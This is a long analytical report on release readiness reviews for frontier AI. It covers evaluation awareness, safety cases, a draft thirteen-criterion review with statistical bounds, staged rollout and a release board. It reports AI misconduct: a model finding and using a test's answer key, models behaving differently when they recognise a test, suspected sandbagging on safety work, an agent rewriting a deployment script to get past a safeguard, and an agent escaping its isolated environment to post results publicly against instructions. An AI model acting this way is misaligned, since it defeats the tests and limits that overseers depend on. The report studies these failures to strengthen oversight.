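Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the questions in a web-research test were oddly specific, guessed which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it. The paper also cites Anthropic research on a model's internal activity, which found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard programming benchmark and 16% of a destructive-coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations.

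A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would outside one, so recognition alone does not invalidate the result. The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested made it act covertly more often, which suggests that recognising the test was partly responsible for its good behaviour.

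*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found a weaker pattern, with no systematic effect overall. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% when it did not. Obviously dangerous tasks might prompt both suspicion and caution, which would explain some of that gap. In one case, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be the correct answer, then decided the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured the liquid.

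Vishwarupe and colleagues give a simple measure of the problem. Let *P*_T be the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions and *P*_D its rate in ordinary use. The evaluation differential is

ED = *P*_T − *P*_D

Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer will accept up to 10% in use. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5% + 20% = 25%, which is far over the limit even though the model passed the test.

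More tests of the same kind will not reveal whether a model behaves differently in test-like settings than in ordinary ones, and neither will a single average over both. A model that behaves well in every test-like setting and badly in every ordinary one scores 50% over an equal mix of the two, and so does a model that behaves well half the time in each. Evaluators have to measure the two conditions separately to tell these models apart.

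Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit that does so. The auditor repeats the same task under conditions that resemble ordinary use and compares the results, then removes possible clues one at a time to see which ones matter. If the auditor cannot construct a realistic version of ordinary use, the developer should not claim that the test result applies there. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that measures how easily models recognise particular tests, which could help developers replace the most obvious ones.

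*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) draws on eight experiments with 37 open models and warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it.

The best reply is to measure behaviour outside the laboratory, as the Volkswagen researchers did. OpenAI did something similar when it replayed its employees' real coding tasks, and a staged rollout also provides real conditions. However, nobody can give a model a real opportunity to attack a power grid to see whether it would, so the behaviour that matters most is the hardest to test realistically. Investigators could also look for the rule in Volkswagen's software, whereas any such rule in a model would be spread across billions of numbers.

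Of the eight differences, this one comes closest to invalidating the review. It invalidates a release decision that depends on low rates of deception or sabotage in tests the model can recognise as tests, and it weakens most other behavioural criteria to a lesser degree. It does little damage to evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, because a successful attack in a test still shows that the model can carry it out. The browser attack that helped establish GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating is therefore stronger evidence than the model's clean record on planted temptations.

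### Evidence that ages quickly

Waymo's reviewers can build up evidence over years because they can draw on road data from similar earlier releases. A developer of frontier models has less time to gather evidence, and a more capable model may fail in ways its predecessor could not. For example, years of harmless mistakes by models that could not break out of a test environment would be little help in predicting how the first model able to break out would behave.

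A model's abilities can also grow after release, without changes to its weights, as people write better prompts and connect it to better tools. Buhl and colleagues add a buffer for this. In their example, the developer assumes a year's worth of improvement from prompting and tools, plus further training using over 10% of the original training's computing power. Once progress exceeds the buffer, the developer must prepare a new safety case. The forecast behind the buffer may be wrong, but at least the approval does not last indefinitely.

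Some evidence ages more slowly. If staff failed to answer an alarm last month, that failure is no less relevant to a more capable model. Evaluators can keep old tests to detect regressions while treating old passes with suspicion. This difference from vehicles adds work, because the developer has to repeat much of the review for each model and sometimes between models. It would defeat the review only if models changed faster than anyone could test them, and the developer could then slow the releases.

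### The dispute over safety cases

Waymo documents and challenges its method in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. OpenAI wants a safety case for each major training run, but researchers disagree about whether safety cases suit frontier AI.

Buhl and colleagues argue for using safety cases for frontier AI. Engineers adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that compliance with design rules did not make companies think comprehensively about safety. A developer writing a safety case for a model would have to state where the argument applies, what level of safety it must show, why the claims support that conclusion and what evidence supports the claims. A developer reporting that a model stayed below a capability threshold would also have to explain why models below that threshold are safe enough.

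Their example is a safety case for a public model that many people can use for almost anything, so they do not think open-ended use rules one out. The argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, and the evidence is tests for particular dangerous abilities. They present this as a sketch and do not claim it would be sufficient. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, although most practitioners think they do.

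Feakins and colleagues accept that safety cases are useful but object to how AI researchers have used them. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases focus on the release decision and rely on the finished model not behaving dangerously in tests. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where a plane is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not merely because it stayed in the air during testing.

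Supporters of borrowing the method point to its record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. If AI developers keep the name but leave out the practices those industries rely on, that record is little evidence for the AI version. The result may be what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

Some of the criticism concerns ordinary technique. One published template cites test results for its claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two. Feakins and colleagues would also require a named risk owner to accept whatever risk remains or pay for further safeguards. In their example, a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the risk owner accepts that this may make it more sycophantic. The GPT-4o episode suggests that such a side effect needs its own limit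 before anyone accepts it.

The two papers are closer than the criticism implies. Buhl and colleagues mention that developers in some settings start a safety case before development and keep updating it. Their main example is release, but they think safety cases may also help with decisions such as whether to begin a training run. Feakins and colleagues are still right that earlier stages need more attention, as the Hugging Face attack later showed. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs meet part of their objection.

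Starting earlier does not fix weak evidence. Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods from established industries may not work for frontier AI, and that the field lacks standards from which to derive detailed safety requirements. Even a well-constructed argument can depend on a test that the model recognised as a test.

Ziosi and colleagues raise the more basic doubt that safety cases, which engineers designed for mature technical systems, are less valuable when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case cannot rule out a danger nobody has thought of, and a long, orderly document may make people forget that. This objection is strongest against a claim that a general chatbot is acceptably safe for every use. It is weaker against a limited claim, such as that a model in a sealed test environment cannot reach the internet, because engineers can list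 the connections and test each one.

A developer also has to judge the overall risk when the individual risks are very different. Some industries let a company accept a higher risk in one place if it reduces risk by at least as much elsewhere. With AI, that might mean accepting a greater risk of cyberattacks because the model gives better medical advice, although different people would suffer the harm and receive the benefit. Company frameworks mostly assess each risk separately and don't specify how to weigh them together. A safety case can make the trade-off visible, but somebody with authority still has to decide whether to allow it.

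## A draft readiness review for a general-purpose model

Engineers can make a stronger safety case for a limited claim than for a broad one, so a coding agent is easier to review than a chatbot. Suppose a developer wants to offer the public a coding agent that runs on the developer's computers, edits customers' code, runs commands and uses any accounts customers connect. Its model is still general-purpose, and some customers will use it for work unrelated to software.

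The draft review below is original to this report, and no company or regulator uses it. Its targets are examples, and nobody has shown that they are strict enough.

### Sorting Waymo's twelve criteria

Six of Waymo's criteria concern the work of its staff, and all six apply to a general-purpose model with little change. Staff can assess how hard a security weakness is to exploit, track an accepted risk to its deadline or prepare to withdraw a release, whether the product is a car or a coding agent. Feakins and colleagues suggest that a more capable system is more likely to need a safe organisation around it, and they criticise AI researchers for implying that arguments about organisational culture matter only for less capable systems.

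Four of the driving criteria must be adapted for a general-purpose model. Predicted collision risk becomes the predicted rate of harmful actions, such as deleting a customer's data without asking. Compliance with the rules of the road becomes respect for permissions and instructions, measured per encounter for the same reason as with school buses. The high-severity assessment covers staged situations in which a mistake would do serious harm, such as when the agent can write to a live database. Impeded progress becomes needless refusals and unfinished work. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database can leave its customer much worse off than one that never started.

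The other two have no counterpart yet. Collision avoidance testing relies on a model of an attentive driver, and nobody has built an equivalent model of a careful engineer. The criterion for vulnerable road users depends on the car detecting who is at risk, but an agent that edits a hospital's booking software never encounters the patients. One useful part of that criterion, the search for similar events across reports, can move into risk management.

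A readiness review for a general-purpose model also needs three criteria that Waymo's list lacks: misuse by determined users, dangerous capabilities and the validity of the tests.

### Thirteen criteria with sample targets

In the table, a "serious" action is similar to OpenAI's level 3: a reasonable user would strongly object to it. A "severe" event causes major, irreversible harm or is part of a broader harmful plan. The targets for staff work do not measure the agent's behaviour, so they are neither aggregate nor event-level.

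| Criterion | Origin | Sample target | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| System safety | Carried over | Staff have analysed every account, file store and network the agent can reach | Staff work |
| Cybersecurity | Carried over | No known flaw lets an outsider control the agent or read another customer's code | Staff work |
| Verification and validation | Carried over | Every safety requirement has a test, and staff have assessed the risk of each failure | Staff work |
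| Conservative severity estimates | Carried over | Staff have dealt with every bug that could plausibly cause severe harm | Staff work |
| Risk management | Carried over | A named person has accepted each remaining risk above "very low" | Staff work |
| Field monitoring | Carried over | In drills, staff pause the agent within 15 minutes for 95% of planted alerts | Staff work |
| Harmful actions | Predicted collision risk | Serious actions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, with 95% confidence | Aggregate |
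| Permissions | Rules of the road | The agent respects 99% of the restrictions it meets and never disables a safety control | Both |
| High-severity situations | High-severity assessment | No severe event in 300 runs of each staged situation | Event-level |
| Unfinished work | Impeded progress | The agent needlessly refuses or abandons fewer than 2% of legitimate tasks | Aggregate |
| Misuse | New | A skilled team finds no serious jailbreak in 500 hours | Event-level |
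| Dangerous capabilities | New | The agent shows no dangerous ability that its safeguards do not cover | Event-level |
| Validity of the tests | New | The agent mentions being tested at most twice as often in tests as in real use | Aggregate |

OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks shows roughly how strict the target for harmful actions is. GPT-6 Astra would pass, with a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 1,200 on its rate of serious flags. GPT-5.6 Sol would fail, with an upper bound of about 1 in 610. Anyone who proposed this target now would know both results, so it could not count as fixed in advance for either model.

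Even a model that passes the review could take many serious actions if it runs enough tasks. At Astra's observed rate, 10 million tasks a day would produce about 6,300 serious actions a day, unless monitors stopped some of them. Reviewers should therefore approve a rate of serious actions and a number of tasks together.

The misuse target specifies hours of expert effort because standard sets of harmful requests are too small to detect rare failures reliably. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that produces harmful output for 1 in 1,000 prompts. The model would get through StrongREJECT, a widely used set of 313 prompts, without a failure 73% of the time. Even no failures on the largest set in the paper, which has 2,100 prompts, would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 700.

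Attackers also get more than one try, so a misuse result should always state how many attempts they had. The testing company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that an agent would read during its work. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

For dangerous capabilities, evaluators often divide a long task into steps and test each one separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the meaning of a clean result depends on what happens after a failure. In its example, an agent has failed all ten tries at each of a task's four steps. With 97.5% confidence, the agent's chance of completing the whole task in use stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but for only 10 if it keeps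 its progress.

If the agent has a small chance *p* of passing each of *k* steps, its chance of finishing within *B* attempts is roughly *Bpᵏ* when failures erase progress and (*Bp*)*ᵏ*/*k*! when they don't. A coding agent usually keeps its files and notes, so reviewers should assume the second case unless the developer wipes the workspace. Both formulas assume the agent is no better at any step in real use than in the test.

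Astra would fail the sample target for validity. Its reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, though those records came from several different models. Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is very worried that Astra deliberately does badly on safety work it dislikes. That is one researcher's suspicion, but OpenAI's tests suggest the company would probably not catch a model doing this. Under the draft, reviewers therefore disregard low scores for dangerous abilities when the tests fail on validity, and require the same safeguards as if the model had those abilities.

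### What 54,000 clean tasks allow

Suppose the agent completes 54,000 test tasks, about as many as in OpenAI's simulation, without a severe event. As with Astra, the 95% upper bound on the rate of severe events is then 1 in 18,000 tasks. If the public gave the agent 10 million tasks a day, the test result would be consistent with up to 556 severe events a day. At 10,000 tasks a day, the upper limit would be about one every two days.

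The true rate may be far lower, or zero. A staged rollout lets the developer find out while few people are exposed. If the rate were 1 in 18,000, a release limited to 10,000 tasks a day would have a 98% chance of producing at least one severe event within a week, and the developer could then stop the rollout. If the developer had instead started at 10 million tasks a day and needed a day to notice the problem and withdraw the agent, it could expect about 556 severe events.

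Each stage completed without a severe event also adds evidence for the next. In this schedule, every stage lasts 30 days, and the developer stops at the first severe event.

| Stage | Tasks a day | Clean tasks beforehand | Upper bound on the rate | Severe events a day still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 54,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 354,000 | 1 in 118,000 | 0.85 |
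| 3 | 1 million | 3.4 million | 1 in 1.1 million | 0.89 |
| 4 | 10 million | 33.4 million | 1 in 11 million | 0.90 |

The developer can calculate a new bound after each stage without weakening the 95% confidence. If the agent's true rate of severe events were above a bound, it would have had less than a 5% chance of completing every task up to that point without one.

This schedule reaches full scale after 90 days, and each new model would have to restart it, beginning with its own tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A developer that kept to the schedule would have to release new models less often or accept weaker evidence.

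After three clean stages, the bound still allows about 330 severe events a year at full scale. Lowering it to one a year would take about 11 billion clean tasks, or three years at full use. For the worst harms, reviewers have to rely on evidence that the agent lacks the ability to cause them or cannot reach the target.

### When the bound fails

These bounds assume that the monitor detects every severe event. If it catches only half of them, 54,000 clean tasks support a bound of 1 in 9,000. OpenAI says the monitor has raised its most serious flag only for false alarms and for artificial cases built to test it. These cases are useful, but they cannot establish how often the monitor would miss a real severe event.

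The bound also depends on what counts as a task. OpenAI regenerated only the final turn of each conversation. If a customer's task takes ten turns and each is equally risky, the bound per task is 1 in 1,800. Later turns may well be riskier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

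Real tasks may also differ from the test tasks. Suppose 1% of customers' tasks are of a kind the test left out, such as repairing a live payment system. At full scale, that is 100,000 tasks a day for which the test provides no direct evidence. If 1 in 1,000 of them ended in a severe event, the agent would cause 100 a day and could still have a perfect test record. The pilot should therefore include the kinds of customers who will use the full release. If it were limited to the developer's friends and employees, it would produce a reassuring bound that may not hold for those customers.

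The bound is weakest against users who look for failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five small open models on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers per request and no jailbreak, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. A cap on the total number of tasks does not address this, so the draft also limits repeated attempts by each user and treats a burst of near-identical requests as a warning sign.

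### Forecasting rare behaviour

Researchers have published several ways to learn more from a limited test. The most thoroughly checked method for ordinary use is deployment simulation, which OpenAI later used to replay its employees' coding tasks with Astra. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used it to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur in ChatGPT conversations, then compared the predictions with what happened after release. The whole study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four GPT-5-series models.

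The most useful result in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) is that the simulation usually predicted whether a problem would become more or less common. When the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation's typical predicted rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

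For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation was no better overall than simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It beat this assumption in 11 of 20 categories. It was more useful where behaviour had changed substantially, which is also where forecasts are most needed for a release decision.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, so even a tenfold safety margin would have been too small. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real systems, which engineers may be able to fix.

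Simulation also cannot find very rare behaviour. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 10 million messages a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 50 times a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that had not yet appeared in a test. They measured the probability that each request would produce the unwanted behaviour, even when the answer they happened to get was harmless. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. If *Q*(*n*) is the highest probability to expect among *n* requests, they found that

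−log(−log *Q*(*n*)) ≈ *c* + *d* log *n*

where *c* and *d* are constants they estimated from the ten riskiest requests in the test. This is a straight line, so they could extend it to larger values of *n*.

Misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Underestimates matter because they give false reassurance. Across all settings, 34% of the forecasts of the worst request were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

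The researchers tested the method on deployments up to about a thousand times as large as the test. At 10 million tasks a day, one day of deployment is about 185 times the 54,000 test tasks, which is within that range, but a year is about 68,000 times, which is well outside it. The method also assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same source, and it does not cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

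Angell and colleagues estimated the danger of a single request more cheaply, using a technique called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change. For *k* sampled answers, the estimated probability of harm is

(1/*k*) × Σ *hᵢ* × *pᵢ* / *qᵢ*

Here *hᵢ* is 1 if answer *i* is harmful and 0 if not, *pᵢ* is that answer's probability under the real model, and *qᵢ* is its probability under the unsafe model. A harmful answer that is 100 times as likely under the unsafe model therefore counts as one hundredth of an answer.

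The technique needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. With 500 answers, it could estimate a harmful-answer probability of about 1 in 10,000, whereas ordinary testing with 500 answers would find no harmful ones about 95% of the time. But innocent rewording sometimes changed a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence that another is safe.

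Some methods estimate the probability of a rare behaviour by searching for the inputs that trigger it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that for the rarest behaviours such a search often finds no trigger, which produces an estimate of zero. Under the draft, a zero obtained this way does not count as evidence of safety.

In the draft, reviewers use deployment simulation to forecast how often the model will take harmful actions, and they compare that forecast with the previous model's real rate. They use importance sampling and the extended line to help decide which requests the misuse team should attack first. None of these methods is enough on its own to approve a release.

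### Who decides

Waymo, OpenAI and Anthropic approve their own releases, but the draft gives the decision to a five-member release board. Two members are the developer's heads of safety and security, whose pay does not depend on launches or revenue. A regulator appoints the other three for fixed terms, and they hold no shares in the developer and do no other work for it. The chief executive and product managers can argue for a release but have no vote.

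A developer could reasonably object that outsiders know less about its model than it does. The outsiders would need their own technical staff and access to the model from the start of the review, and the developer would have to pay for both through the regulator. The review would also be slow if the regulator was short of experts.

The specialists who run each test propose its target, and the board sets it before anyone tests the release candidate. The regulator consults the public about how much serious and severe harm is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools and hospitals. The board could similarly set stricter targets for agents that work on hospital software. The board should also state how it weighed the benefits of the release and the cost of further safeguards.

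The board then files the targets in a dated public register, or with the regulator if publishing them would help attackers. Williams and colleagues similarly registered their forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved their method and registered new forecasts before looking at the real data. They later found two errors that had made their method look better than it was, and published the corrected results. Outsiders can follow every change. METR had no such record to check when OpenAI told it that the thresholds for gpt-oss were "pre-registered".

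Approval must be unanimous, so every board member has a veto, like each senior reviewer of OpenAI's training runs. A member who refuses must explain why in writing and describe the evidence that would change the decision. The chief executive can cancel an approved release but cannot overrule a refusal.

For approved and rejected models alike, the developer publishes each target and result, the conditions of approval and any dissent. Each result must include the number of trials and how staff chose them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined companies' reports of zero or near-zero failures and found counts that can't be compared. OpenAI's figure covered repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's covered different tasks with up to 30 attempts at each. If a company doesn't report the number of trials, nobody can calculate a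 bound on the failure rate.

Before launch, the board also sets the triggers for withdrawal. The developer restores the previous version after any severe event, after a serious jailbreak that it cannot block within a day, or if monitoring is down for more than an hour. It stops expanding the release if serious actions in a week exceed twice the forecast. At 10,000 tasks a day and Astra's rate, the forecast would be about 44 a week, and the count would almost never reach twice that by chance. A daily trigger would be less reliable, because the count would reach twice the daily forecast by chance about once every 80 days.

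OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports starting with a small release, but it also shows that withdrawing a model cannot undo what it has already disclosed. The company had told the model to post the results of a programming contest only on Slack. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its isolated environment, then submitted the results to the contest's public GitHub page. Earlier models had given up when the environment blocked them, so existing tests did not cover this behavior. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Nobody was hurt, but if the model had posted a customer's private code, rolling back the release would not have undone the leak.

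### A veto or an overall judgement

The board still needs a rule for mixed results. One option is to reject any release that misses a target, which is simple and hard to evade but rejects good releases too often. If each of the 13 criteria has a 5% chance of wrongly failing an acceptable agent, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. A developer that had about half its good releases rejected this way would soon press for easier targets.

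The other option is to weigh all the evidence together, as Waymo does. This allows for noisy tests and criteria that conflict. But OpenAI also weighed its evidence together when it approved the GPT-4o update.

The draft uses a veto for four findings and leaves the rest to overall judgement. The board must refuse a release if the agent causes a severe event in testing, disables a safety control without permission, has a serious jailbreak, or shows a dangerous ability that its safeguards do not cover. Under the same assumptions, using four vetoes lowers the chance of a wrongful failure to 19%. All four depend on something the agent or its testers did, so they rely much less on uncertain risk estimates.

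Under these rules, the board would have refused GPT-6 Astra in the form OpenAI tested, because the model rewrote a deployment script to get past a safeguard. Perhaps every current model would fail in the same way, and a rule that no model can pass would not last long. But the developer could restrict the release instead of waiting for a perfect model. If the agent has no permission to deploy code or edit the deployment script, it cannot repeat that failure, and the board can review the narrower product.

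The four vetoes also limit how far a good average can offset a serious failure. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong essay, objects to broad claims about alignment that rely on counts from everyday tasks. In line with that objection, the draft lets the board use a low rate of harmful actions to support a claim about everyday tasks, but not to offset a serious jailbreak.

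### The steps that rest on judgement

The table follows the review in order and marks the steps for which no test or calculation can supply the answer.

| Step | Who does it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Define the release, its users and its access | Developer | Records |
| Define serious and severe harm | Board, after public consultation | Judgement alone |
| Set the targets | Board | Judgement alone |
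| List the hazards | Safety staff | Analysis, but judgement alone on whether the list is complete |
| Test the agent | Specialists and outside testers | Measurement |
| Decide whether the tests resemble real use | Outside testers | Measurement for existing uses, judgement alone for new ones |
| Apply the four vetoes | Board | Observed events |
| Weigh the other results | Board | Judgement alone |
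| Set the size of the first stage | Board | Calculation from the upper bound |
| Expand, pause or withdraw | Monitoring staff | Triggers fixed beforehand |

People can make these judgements well or badly, and written reasons would help outsiders tell which. For example, the board cannot prove that a hazard list is complete, but it can ask two teams to write separate lists and then compare them. If each team finds many hazards that the other missed, there are probably more that neither found.

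The definition of severe harm may affect the outcome more than any test. Suppose the agent deletes the only copy of a small company's customer records. A single case ends the rollout if the board classes it as severe, but if the board classes it as serious, the sample target could allow almost 10,000 such deletions a day at full scale.
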